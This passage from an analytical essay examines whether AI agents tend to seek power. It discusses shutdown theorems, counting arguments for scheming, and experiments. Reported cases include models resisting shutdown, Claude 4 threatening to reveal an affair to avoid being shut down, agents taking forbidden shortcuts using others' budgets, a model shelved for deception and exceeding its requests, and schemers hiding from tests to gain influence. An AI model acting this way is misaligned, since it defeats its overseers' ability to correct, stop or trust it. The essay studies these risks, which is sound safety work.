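6. If there are n states that the agent can keep returning to, there are n such swaps, and they all give different results. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown.
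7. Assume that training picks one of the compatible reward functions at random, with equal probability. The agent then avoids shutdown with a probability of at least n/(n + 1).

Suppose the shutdown state has a reward of 8, which the agent receives once, and another state has a reward of 3 and two expected visits after discounting, for a total of 6. The agent therefore shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 3 and the other state worth 2 × 8 = 16, so the agent stays on.

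The swap is guaranteed to work only if the agent can make more than one discounted visit to the other state. Suppose the agent needs 30 steps to get there and can then stay forever. At γ = 0.9, that is about 0.5 discounted visits, so the state doesn't count towards n. At γ = 0.99, it is about 75, so it does. Krakovna and Kramar's guaranteed majority therefore grows as the agent becomes more patient.

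Counting the shutdown reward only once affects how many goals favour staying on. Suppose the only alternative is a state whose reward counts ten times after discounting, and the two rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Shutdown is better only if its reward is more than ten times the other state's, so 95% of these goals favour staying on, although the theorem guarantees only 50%. If the rewards are between −1 and 1 instead, the figure falls to 50%, because staying on multiplies negative rewards by ten as well as positive ones. Allowing negative rewards matters much less when there are many alternatives, since at least one of them will probably have a positive reward.

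The fifth step also depends on the agent having been unable to reach the new states during training. If it could have reached them, a goal that valued them highly enough would have led it to go there, so swapping the rewards could produce a goal that doesn't fit the agent's record. CoinRun meets this condition because an agent can't move the coin, and so can't get from a training level to one where the coin is elsewhere.

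Only the seventh step assumes a measure. The earlier steps concern shares of a set. Krakovna and Kramar list the random pick among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax or investigate. They could have assumed slightly less, since any distribution symmetric over the unvisited states gives the same bound. But even this weaker assumption is a strong claim about training, because it implies that what an agent learns in the states it visits has no effect on how it values the unvisited ones.

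Thorstad (2026) objects to this in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake and could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. If every assignment of values to these new outcomes were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be one in four, and adding more bad options would reduce it further. But someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes hardly needs separate training not to steal an albino snake. Thorstad argues that today's AI systems likewise learn general features such as theft, and respond to those features in new situations.

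### Why the pick is not random

The CoinRun agent's behavior supports Thorstad's objection, even though Krakovna and Kramar use it to show how training can go wrong. A reward function picked at random from the compatible ones would give unrelated values to the new states, so the agent would probably have headed for a different arbitrary spot in each new level. Instead, it ran competently to the end every time. According to a later discussion of the experiment, placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. If the reward function were picked at random, that change should have fixed almost nothing, since the levels the agent still hadn't seen would have been as unconstrained as before.

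A toy example shows how a training method can favour one compatible goal over another. An agent has to choose between two exits, and it gives each of them this score:

score = a × coin + b × end

Here "coin" is 1 for an exit with a coin and 0 otherwise, "end" is 3 for an exit at the end of the level and 0 otherwise, and a and b are the network's two parameters. In training, one exit always has both features and the other has neither, so the agent chooses correctly if a + 3b is above 0. In the test, one exit has the coin and the other is at the end of the level, so the agent chooses the exit with the coin only if a is greater than 3b.

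If we pick a and b at random, with every direction in the plane equally likely, and keep the pairs that pass training, about 20% of those pairs produce a network that goes for the coin. The share would be 50% if "end" were 1 instead of 3 for an exit at the end, so it depends on how the network represents its input.

Gradient-based training gives neither figure. If both parameters start at 0 and the developers show the agent the correct exit each time, every update changes the parameters in proportion to the features, so b grows three times as fast as a. When a is 0.1, b is 0.3, so the exit at the end scores 0.9 and the coin scores 0.1. Every agent trained this way therefore ignores the coin.

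Now suppose the two features are at different exits in a few of the training levels, and the developers show the agent that the coin is correct. The agent already gets the ordinary levels right with high confidence, so those levels produce hardly any updates. The exceptional levels produce large updates that raise a and lower b until the coin outweighs the end. A few examples can therefore have a large effect if they separate two features that otherwise always occur together.

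A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In the toy example, this bias first made the result worse than a random pick, and then made that result easy to correct.

### Counting schemers

According to a counting argument, training will probably produce a certain kind of goal because there are more possible goals of that kind. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith discussed a well-known example about schemers, which are models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. On the strict version, models that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals to get a high reward, while schemers could have a very wide range of long-term goals, since performing well now would help with nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers that get a high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect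 training to produce one.

The hazy version is more cautious. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training won't select a schemer. Both versions rely on instrumental convergence for the claim that scheming would serve many different goals, and both need something more to turn that claim into a probability.

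*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues for a similar conclusion without counting goals. A misaligned model that expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour will behave well during training, and the high reward it gets will reinforce the misaligned goals that led it to behave well. But a high reward would reinforce an honest model's goals in the same way. The argument therefore shows how a misaligned goal could survive training, but it doesn't show that such a goal is more likely than an aligned one.

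In 2024 the AI researchers Belrose and Pope argued against both versions of the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They constructed a parallel argument that wrongly predicts overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, whereas an overfitted network can do almost anything on them. There are "more" overfitted networks, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one. Many researchers once believed something like this, but networks usually generalise.

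One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network saw 992 problems in training. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 right, and a randomly chosen one would have only a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right. The share of these functions that get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Yet networks trained on these problems generalised to new ones.

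Belrose and Pope reject one possible explanation, that networks can't represent the bad functions, because Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that do. They deliberately trained networks to fit the training data and fail on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly perfect results in training but did no better than chance on new examples. In one case, ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of the new examples right, although nearby networks got less than 53% right, where guessing would give 50%. Belrose and Pope also point out that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, even though they can represent more functions, most of which are bad.

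Responding to a draft, Carlsmith said he found the hazy version more compelling than the strict one, though he had described the hazy version as "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answered that the overfitting argument has a hazy version too. There seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit, but it would have been a mistake to give overfitting much weight for that reason alone.

A critic objected that researchers have had decades to find methods that avoid overfitting, that someone who didn't know those methods would have been right to expect it, and that nobody yet knows the equivalent methods for avoiding scheming. The results about wide networks suggest that careful technique isn't the only reason networks avoid overfitting. But overfitting shows up as soon as someone tests the network on new examples, so researchers could try one method after another and keep what worked,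 whereas a schemer would deliberately pass such tests. Networks' success on new examples is therefore strong evidence against using counting to make predictions, but weaker evidence that networks won't scheme.

A reader's comment on the essay quotes its conclusion that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting the counting argument isn't enough to support such a low figure. Belrose and Pope also offer some positive evidence. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it was no longer being tested. This is a reasonable consideration, but they don't measure how much it lowers the probability. Turner also rejects the counting argument, but doesn't claim to have shown that alignment is easy.

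### What to count instead

Some defenders of counting arguments say they never meant to count functions. The AI safety researcher Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid, and said his own arguments concerned either parameter settings or simplicity. Many different parameter settings can produce the same function, so counting parameter settings can give a very different result from counting functions.

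Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b. Only the product ab affects what it does. If we count functions by spreading ab evenly between −1 and 1, 10% of them respond only weakly to the input, with a product between −0.1 and 0.1. If we count parameter settings by spreading a and b evenly between −1 and 1, 33% do. Small products are more common in the second case because ab is small whenever either a or b is small.

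Turner cites some evidence that the share of parameter settings that produce a function approximates well the probability that gradient-based training will find it. Counting parameter settings would then be much better than counting functions. But a counting argument for scheming would have to estimate what share of the settings that fit the training data lead to scheming. Turner replied to Hubinger that nobody understands the parameter space of large networks well enough to do this, and Hubinger agreed.

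In another discussion, one participant defended weighted counting, which weights each solution by its probability. On every reasonable measure this participant could think of, most of the weight was on AI systems that cared about something other than human values. A critic compared this to estimating the bias of a coin that has come up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly all possible guesses about the bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 60%. The critic also asked why the same reasoning didn't rule out things that networks already do well, such as following instructions in languages that their instruction training didn't include.

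The dispute continued in 2026, when a forum post compared counting arguments to Bertrand's question about random chords. The author argued that counting goals requires reducing a very complicated system to a few features we understand, and that the proportions depend on which features we choose. One reader replied that nearly every way of describing the possibilities would give friendly goals only a tiny share. The author responded that this was itself a counting argument, applied to the ways of describing the possibilities.

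The same reader suggested counting all possible parameter settings of one gigantic network. Some would be superintelligent, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The author accepted that this was a more reasonable starting point, but applied the same reasoning to animals. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, since most would produce blobs of brain or similar tissue. Yet evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs, and we would need to know something about natural selection to predict that.

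The reader's own guesses support this point. The reader put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10^9999, but raised it to perhaps 20% if the network had first learned to predict text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. These numbers were only illustrations, but on this view, as the reader acknowledged, the answer depends almost entirely on the estimated effects of training, so the original count matters very little.

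### Whether the goal is a separate part

Shuffled goals make the most sense for an agent whose goal is separate from its abilities. Carlsmith describes such an agent as having a "goal slot" attached to a goal-achieving engine. If we changed the goal in the slot from cherries to bananas, the engine would pursue bananas just as competently. Someone who holds this view could argue that indifference is appropriate for goals but not for behaviour, because the goal explains the behaviour. That would support the counting argument for scheming without also supporting the one for overfitting.

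Belrose and Pope think networks are unlikely to have a separate goal slot, because such a network has to keep a lot of information that is useless for its current goal but might help with another one. Specialising is usually more efficient. They expect networks to learn many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts, and people may or may not find it convenient to describe these rules as a goal.

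Even a network with an explicit internal objective may not pursue that objective in general. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for possible operation plans, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. If the system considered vastly more plans, it might choose one that had staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It would be less likely to choose a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because nothing in its training data would make blackmail look like a sign of a safe operation.

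This is a good reason not to assume a goal slot, but some systems may be closer to having one than others. For example, the hospital system's search is separate from its estimates, so its owners could easily replace the risk of lawsuits with the cost of the operation. Belrose later told critics that the argument about goal slots was only a fallback, because the counting argument fails anyway if the principle of indifference is invalid.

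### What trained language models do

Language models let us check what training has produced, although the evidence is hard to interpret. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused, explaining that it would be trying to save lives and reduce suffering. A random goal compatible with "cure cancer quickly" would be unlikely to include these limits. But the answer mainly shows that the model understands morality, which doesn't guarantee that it would act morally.

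Tests of behaviour have been less reassuring. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, did so between 88% and 95% of the time. The experimenters then tried adding instructions:

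| Added instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the current task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over literally any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

Thorstad doesn't find the original result surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. In a follow-up, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind told three models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with a final goal of staying switched on should have resisted more after being told this, so the earlier behaviour looks more like persistence with an assigned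 task, or confusion about conflicting instructions, than like evidence of such a goal.

These results don't fit the idea of a random pick well. If each model had drawn its values for a new situation at random, one added sentence would not have reduced resistance so reliably. The differences between models also suggest that details of training matter a lot, since the same instruction almost eliminated resistance in two models but left it at 72% in a third. Thorstad adds that this is one study of one task in which nobody could get hurt. The models are from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

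### Which other goals are close by

Thorstad's objection about motivational inertness was that an agent's shuffled values may not be values it could easily have had. This is hard to test in people, because we can't raise someone again with slightly different experiences, but we can change a trained agent's training slightly and see what values it develops.

In CoinRun, swapping the values of "coin" and "end of the level" turns the goal that the agent seemed to have into the one its developers wanted, and changing a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to produce this swap. Thorstad's objection therefore doesn't apply to every shuffle. But in the original training, the coin was always at the end of the level. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a similarly small change would swap the agent's values for two arbitrary positions in the game, and most of the shuffles in the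 theorems are arbitrary in this way.

The poisoned networks' parameters were usually close to those of the networks that generalised well, but ordinary training didn't produce them, and the experimenters had to aim for them deliberately. A harmful goal could likewise be only a small parameter change away and still be a very unlikely result of normal training. A nearby harmful goal might be of more concern if somebody planned to tamper with the network or train it further. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) investigates a related problem, the fragility of good behaviour in an agent that doesn't resist shutdown.

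Thorstad accepts that learned goals sometimes go wrong in new situations. He gives the example of an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place with many keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But he argues that such cases mostly involve simple systems, and that broader training makes them less likely. He also thinks an agent would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

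That seems right for an agent that has met many examples of serious harm and learned to avoid it. It is less clear for an agent that has to stop in the middle of a harmless task. "Do what people ask" and "finish the task" usually recommend the same actions, just as the coin was usually at the end of the level. If training never includes a request to stop halfway, both goals fit it equally well, and the agent could easily have either. Thorstad agrees with proposals to include plenty of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks in training. In the toy example with the two exits, just a few levels of that kind changed which goal the agent learned.

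## The tasks developers want done

Companies train AI systems to do work that somebody will pay for. One version of the case for instrumental convergence therefore considers only the goals that people will want AI to pursue, such as running a business, doing research or winning a market. These are a tiny part of all possible goals, but an agent could achieve many of them better with more money, more time and more access to other people's systems. This version doesn't depend on what an agent with a random goal would do, because nobody will ask for such an agent.

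Turner argued along these lines in the dispute about the device that records every command. Turner still expected convergence in practice because the goals people might want to give an agent are highly structured. Thorstad finds similar reasoning behind one of Carlsmith's premises, that aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to deploy. People defend this premise on the grounds that it is hard to find useful goals for which power wouldn't be valuable.

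This version counts the jobs that people give to AI agents, which a company could look up in its own records, so it doesn't have to assume that all goals are equally likely or that shuffling a goal's values leaves its probability unchanged. But we still have to decide how to weight the jobs. Suppose a company's agents do 990 six-minute errands in a day, along with ten attempts to increase a business's profits, which run all day. The attempts to increase profits are 1% of the jobs but take up 240 of the agents' 339 working hours, or 71%. The 1% is the relevant figure for a customer who wants to know what a typical job is like, while the 71% is more relevant to a supervisor who checks on agents at random moments, and who will mostly see them trying to increase profits.

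### Open-ended and bounded tasks

Gallow pointed out that an agent that has to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for a hoard of resources. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes on foot, and the agent could first spend 20 minutes borrowing a bicycle that would halve the travel time. For one quart, walking is faster, because using the bicycle takes 35 minutes in total. If the agent has to fetch a quart every day and can keep the bicycle, the total after two days is 60 minutes on foot and 50 with the bicycle. So acquiring something can be worthwhile even for a small task if the agent has to do it repeatedly.

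Now suppose an agent runs a bakery that makes a profit of $100 a day. A second oven would cost $3,000 and add $50 a day. Whether the agent should buy it depends on how the owner words the assignment and how long it lasts:

| Assignment | Effect of buying the oven, one month | Effect of buying the oven, one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make at least $2,000 every month | Misses the target | Misses the first month's target |
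| Make as much as possible | Loses $1,500 | Gains $15,250 |

Only the open-ended, year-long assignment gives the agent a reason to buy the oven. An agent with a monthly target already meets it, and the oven would reduce the first month's profit to $1,500. If sales varied, this agent would have some reason to build up a cash reserve, but that reason would weaken as the reserve grew. The agent that wants as much profit as possible could always use another profitable investment.

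An oven is harmless. The same reasoning would favour taking unapproved money or access only if the gain also outweighed the risks and whatever else the agent cares about.

The argument also assumes that the task becomes the agent's own goal. The bakery's owner probably hopes that the agent will pursue profit only because the owner asked it to. If the agent's final goal is to follow instructions, profit is only a subgoal, and the agent has no reason to keep pursuing it after the owner says to stop. If training has made profit the final goal, the instruction to stop is an obstacle to that goal. Both agents might buy the oven, so the owner couldn't tell from the accounts which goal the agent has.

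Ngo has objected that people often assume AIs will have large-scale goals when they should be arguing for that claim. An opponent had said that the burden of proof was on anyone who expected AI to be fine by default. The opponent argued by analogy that we can be confident a map of an Earth-sized planet on the far side of the galaxy doesn't look like a map of Earth, because maps resembling Earth's are a tiny fraction of all possible maps. Ngo agreed that unbounded, large-scale goals lead to convergent subgoals, but thought we understand goals far too poorly to say that all but a tiny fraction of them lead to disaster. He called the reasoning circular because it assumes that goals are unbounded and concerned with consequences by default, then concludes that bounded goals are very hard to produce. The opponent disagreed, but admitted that Ngo might be right.

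The appeal to the tasks developers want done partly answers Ngo, because it gives a reason to expect large-scale goals. Many people, for example, would like an agent that makes as much money as possible. But this is a reason to expect large-scale assignments, and an agent's goal can be narrower than its assignment or different from it.

### Budgets, deadlines and permissions

Real assignments are also rarely as open-ended as "make as much as possible". The bakery's owner would probably set a budget, check the accounts every month and ask to approve large purchases. A spending limit of $1,000 rules out the oven, however much it would earn. If the owner plans to replace the agent after a month and judges it only on that month's profit, the oven isn't worth buying either. So wanting a profitable bakery isn't quite the same as wanting an agent that maximises profit.

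Most limits on a job go unstated. No owner would think to tell a manager not to burn down the bakery across the street, for example. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language models can often fill in such limits. As Thorstad explains their view, these models show a consistently high degree of moral understanding, so they are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. Older systems had only the score their developers had written down. One agent's score depended on how few unwatered tomatoes were visible, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. A language model asked to look after tomatoes would not interpret the gardener's request that way.

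One could reply that an agent has to learn the limits as reliably as the task, and that training may teach the task better. In the bakery, the agent learns something about making money from every sale, but the spending limit affects it only when it wants to spend more. Thorstad gives an example that fits this worry, although he thinks such failures mostly affect simple systems. An agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful never needed to leave any standing, so it did not learn to. It chopped trees down as fast as it could, which led to deforestation in new environments with fewer trees.

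There is some evidence that ability and restraint can develop separately. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a cybersecurity test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see if they would exceed their permissions. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without OpenAI's usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it was considerably better at cybersecurity. In another test, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission, even when the reviewer was easy to evade and the task was otherwise impossible.

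These results count against the idea that a more capable agent will inevitably care less about its limits. They also support the reply, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already very capable and could presumably understand what an authorised target was. OpenAI adds that earlier models sometimes mistook a user's later message for a new goal and lost track of the original limits. An agent can exceed its permissions in this way without any desire for power.

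### Experiments with different assignments

If convergence holds for the tasks developers want done, agents with different assignments should pursue some of the same subgoals. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten language models on seven different office jobs, including checking a ledger, keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget and finishing an analysis before a computer shut down. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. Most of the shortcuts involved using resources assigned to someone else or interfering with shutdown or maintenance controls. The instructions didn't mention the shortcut, so the models had to find it through the files and tools they had.

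The experimenters ran every job under eight conditions, three times for each model, which makes 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. These are the figures for each condition, out of 210 runs:

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Other features | Runs with the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden | Works | – | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden | Works | Monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
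| Forbidden | Works | Critical stakes | 4 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden | Works | Critical and existential stakes | 3 (1.4%) |
| Vague rules | Works | – | 14 (6.7%) |
| Permitted | Works | – | 17 (8.1%) |
| Permitted | Works | Shortcut doesn't help | 1 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden | Blocked | – | 37 (17.6%) |

In the two conditions where the rules permitted the shortcut, the models took it 17 times when it helped with the job and once when it didn't. This is the best evidence that they took it because it was useful. Experiments need a comparison like this because agents sometimes pursue things that are useless to them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent in a simple grid that always fetched a key when it had to open a locked door to reach its goal, but a key also affected its behaviour when there was no door.

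All seven jobs were bounded, with short time limits and a definite end. An obstacle usually made the forbidden shortcut tempting, rather than an unlimited appetite for resources. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37. Similarly, an agent that only wants one quart of milk might do something drastic if the shop is closed. In more than 80% of the runs where the official procedure was blocked, the models still didn't take the shortcut.

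The type of job also made a large difference, with three of the seven accounting for 73 of the 86 shortcuts. Models took the shortcut in about 10% of runs on those three jobs and just over 1% of runs on the other four. Two of Google's Gemini models took it in about 17% of their runs, while the other eight models averaged 2.2%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never took it. So there was some convergence across jobs, but it was uneven and depended heavily on the model. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say such evidence doesn't establish convergence across final goals. A model that does seven jobs may have the same final goal throughout, such as completing whatever job it is given.

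The records also suggest that understanding the rules may not be enough. The experimenters reviewed all 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 the model had taken a shortcut to get the job done. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document stating the limits. Opening the document doesn't show that the model understood it, but the model at least had the chance to read it. In one job, a model called GLM-5.1 made every permitted saving, was still 500 credits short and took them from another team's budget. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the job unfinished.

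In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, the experimenters repeated three of the jobs with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the experimenters added a reminder of the policy, and also when they instead gave the models an approved way to report the problem.

That may not be reliable enough for an agent that does thousands of jobs. In the four conditions where the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, the models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. If an agent had an independent 2% chance of taking a forbidden shortcut on each such occasion, it would have an 87% chance of taking at least one in 100 occasions. Most real jobs don't offer a tempting shortcut, so reaching that figure would take more than 100 jobs.

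Claude 4 made a threat to avoid a shutdown in experiments by Lynch and colleagues, but those experiments involved much higher stakes and an explicit threat of replacement. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues chose ordinary jobs partly because a model in a dramatic scenario may suspect a test or play a role. Only 11 of their 1,680 runs showed clear signs that the model suspected a test, although a model could suspect one without mentioning it.

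A different kind of experiment follows one model through its training to see whether practice at useful tasks makes it more inclined towards convergent subgoals. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, did this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers had released copies from many stages of its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios from 2025 about matters such as evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and making copies of oneself. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained reasoning of this kind. These were some of the results:

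| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| After imitating example answers | 25% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46% |
| After 800 steps | 22% |
| Final model | 12% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. The last figure was the lowest, though it should have been the highest if practice at such tasks steadily strengthened convergent subgoals. Compared with the model that had only imitated examples, the final model stopped giving answers that reflected these subgoals in 13 scenarios and started giving them in 3.

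The peak of 46% is less certain than the later decline. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that stage, compared with 88% for the final model. The test measures what a model writes about a scenario, which may differ from what it would do with real tools. Problems with checkable answers are also bounded tasks, so the results are only weak evidence about training an agent to run a business for a year.

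### Personal agents in late 2026

By late 2026, people could buy agents that spend money and send email for them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, write emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI tests its models on everyday tasks that are about as bounded as fetching milk, such as ordering groceries, booking classes and unsubscribing from mailing lists.

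But the agent can last much longer than any of its errands. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), Dots run continuously, each on its own cloud computer. This makes them more like the agent that fetches milk every day. If a Dot cared about all its future errands, it would have a reason to keep its access to the user's email and payment accounts, since many errands depend on them. It would often not need to seize that access, because users provide it. Parvez's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026) describes how Dot and Meta's rival agent Muse can both access a user's emails, logins and calendar.

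Developers also have a financial reason to want agents that use fewer resources. OpenAI described Dots as "compute-heavy" and began sending their tasks to cheaper models. Forlini reports that one of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more challenging everyday tasks. More computing power might help an agent do an errand slightly better, but the company paying for it will often prefer the cheaper result. This incentive applies to the developer's own computers, so it doesn't stop an agent from overspending a customer's money.

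OpenAI tests for that sort of problem. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra covers unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access in realistic workplaces. OpenAI found the model significantly less likely to cause them than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the failure rate fell from 22% to 2.4%, and an automatic reviewer reduced it to 1.8%.

The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, as CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) notes, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. On 29 September, OpenAI launched Dots on the older GPT-6 Astra.

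A model that goes beyond a request isn't necessarily seeking power, and it isn't clear from the public reports what GPT-6.1 Astra was trying to achieve. But OpenAI had just produced a model that kept to its limits in several tests and still couldn't count on the next one to do the same. Customers would probably have paid for GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI had released it, so the goals of the agents in use depend on what developers test for as well as on what people want done.

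## Goals weighted by the influence their holders gain

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so whatever goals it had will have little effect on the world. Released models also differ in influence. Some run as millions of copies, spend money and write code for later models, while others have few users. If an agent's goals affect how much influence it gains, a goal that few agents have could still determine a large share of what agents do.

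### Reweighting the shares

To calculate a goal's share of influence, we multiply its share of agents by the relative influence of each agent that has it, and divide by the total for all goals:

new share = (old share × relative influence) / sum over all goals of (old share × relative influence)

Suppose 5% of agents seek power, and each gains twenty times as much influence as each of the others. The power-seekers contribute 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the total, and the others contribute 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The power-seekers therefore hold 1/1.95, or about 51%, of the influence.

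Now suppose developers detect some of the power-seekers and remove them before they gain any influence:

| Power-seekers removed | Share of influence held by the rest |
| --- | --- |
| None | 51% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% |

If AI systems that seek power start with 5% of total influence, and each then gains twenty times the influence it had while other systems gain none, removing 90% of the power-seeking systems at the start still leaves the rest with about twice the original 5%. Developers would have to remove 19 out of 20 to keep that share from growing.

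It also matters why some of them escape. Suppose developers remove 95%, the survivors gain their twentyfold influence, and then the process repeats. If the survivors were lucky, the second round of tests removes 95% of them too, and their share stays at 5%. If they survived because they are good at hiding, the second round may remove none of them, in which case their share rises to 51%.

The relative influence can also be below one. If customers and developers trust power-seekers less and give each of them a twentieth as much influence as each other agent, the original 5% shrinks to about 0.3%.

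### Patterns that expand their own influence

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as patterns that try to expand their own influence. Such patterns tend to succeed, so they can come to dominate a large system unless competition or a deliberate effort holds them back. "Influence" here means power and numbers. A Vox article took it to mean skill at persuading people, a mistake that a reader of the essay pointed out.

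Like a schemer, a model that wants influence has a reason to do well in training. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such models. He was worried partly by the counting argument, but partly reassured that training changes models gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

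Christiano also explained why systems that pass a test might be good at hiding. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Suppression works only while the suppressors can outthink the systems they are trying to catch. If the suppressors are AI systems, they face the same pressure.

The relative influence of power-seekers may also depend on how much control people still have. On Christiano's account, influence-seekers mostly behave well early on because they gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They stop behaving well once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. If so, good behaviour before that point is weak evidence about behaviour after it.

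### Natural selection among AI agents

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a similar argument in Darwinian terms. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions that natural selection requires: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet these conditions without genes. They may have different goals, developers base new agents on old ones, and companies copy the agents that do well.

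Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and it can also break the law when that would help. Hendrycks therefore expects agents with weaker constraints to do better in general. Tarsney similarly argues that extra options never make an agent worse off. But Tarsney's agents choose alone, whereas a company's agent depends on customers, who may prefer to give their bank passwords to an agent that can't steal.

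Even if weaker constraints help, the size of the advantage matters. If the influence of the less constrained agents grows 1% more per month than that of the others, a twentyfold lead takes about 25 years. At 10% more per month, it takes less than three. And if regulators shut down 2% of the less constrained agents every month, a 1% advantage won't keep their share from falling. Hendrycks takes natural selection among AIs as given but leaves its intensity open. He argues that the pressure will be high if AIs adapt quickly, vary a lot and face intense competition.

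Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for selection. If agents keep their goals, it reduces to:

change in share = Cov(goal, influence gained) / average influence gained

Here "goal" is 1 for a power-seeker and 0 for any other agent, and the covariance (Cov) measures how much having the goal and gaining influence vary together. In the 5% example, the covariance is 0.9025 and the average is 1.95, so the share rises by 46 percentage points to 51%. The formula holds even if power-seeking doesn't cause the gain. For example, power-seekers might gain influence because they also happen to be better at coding.

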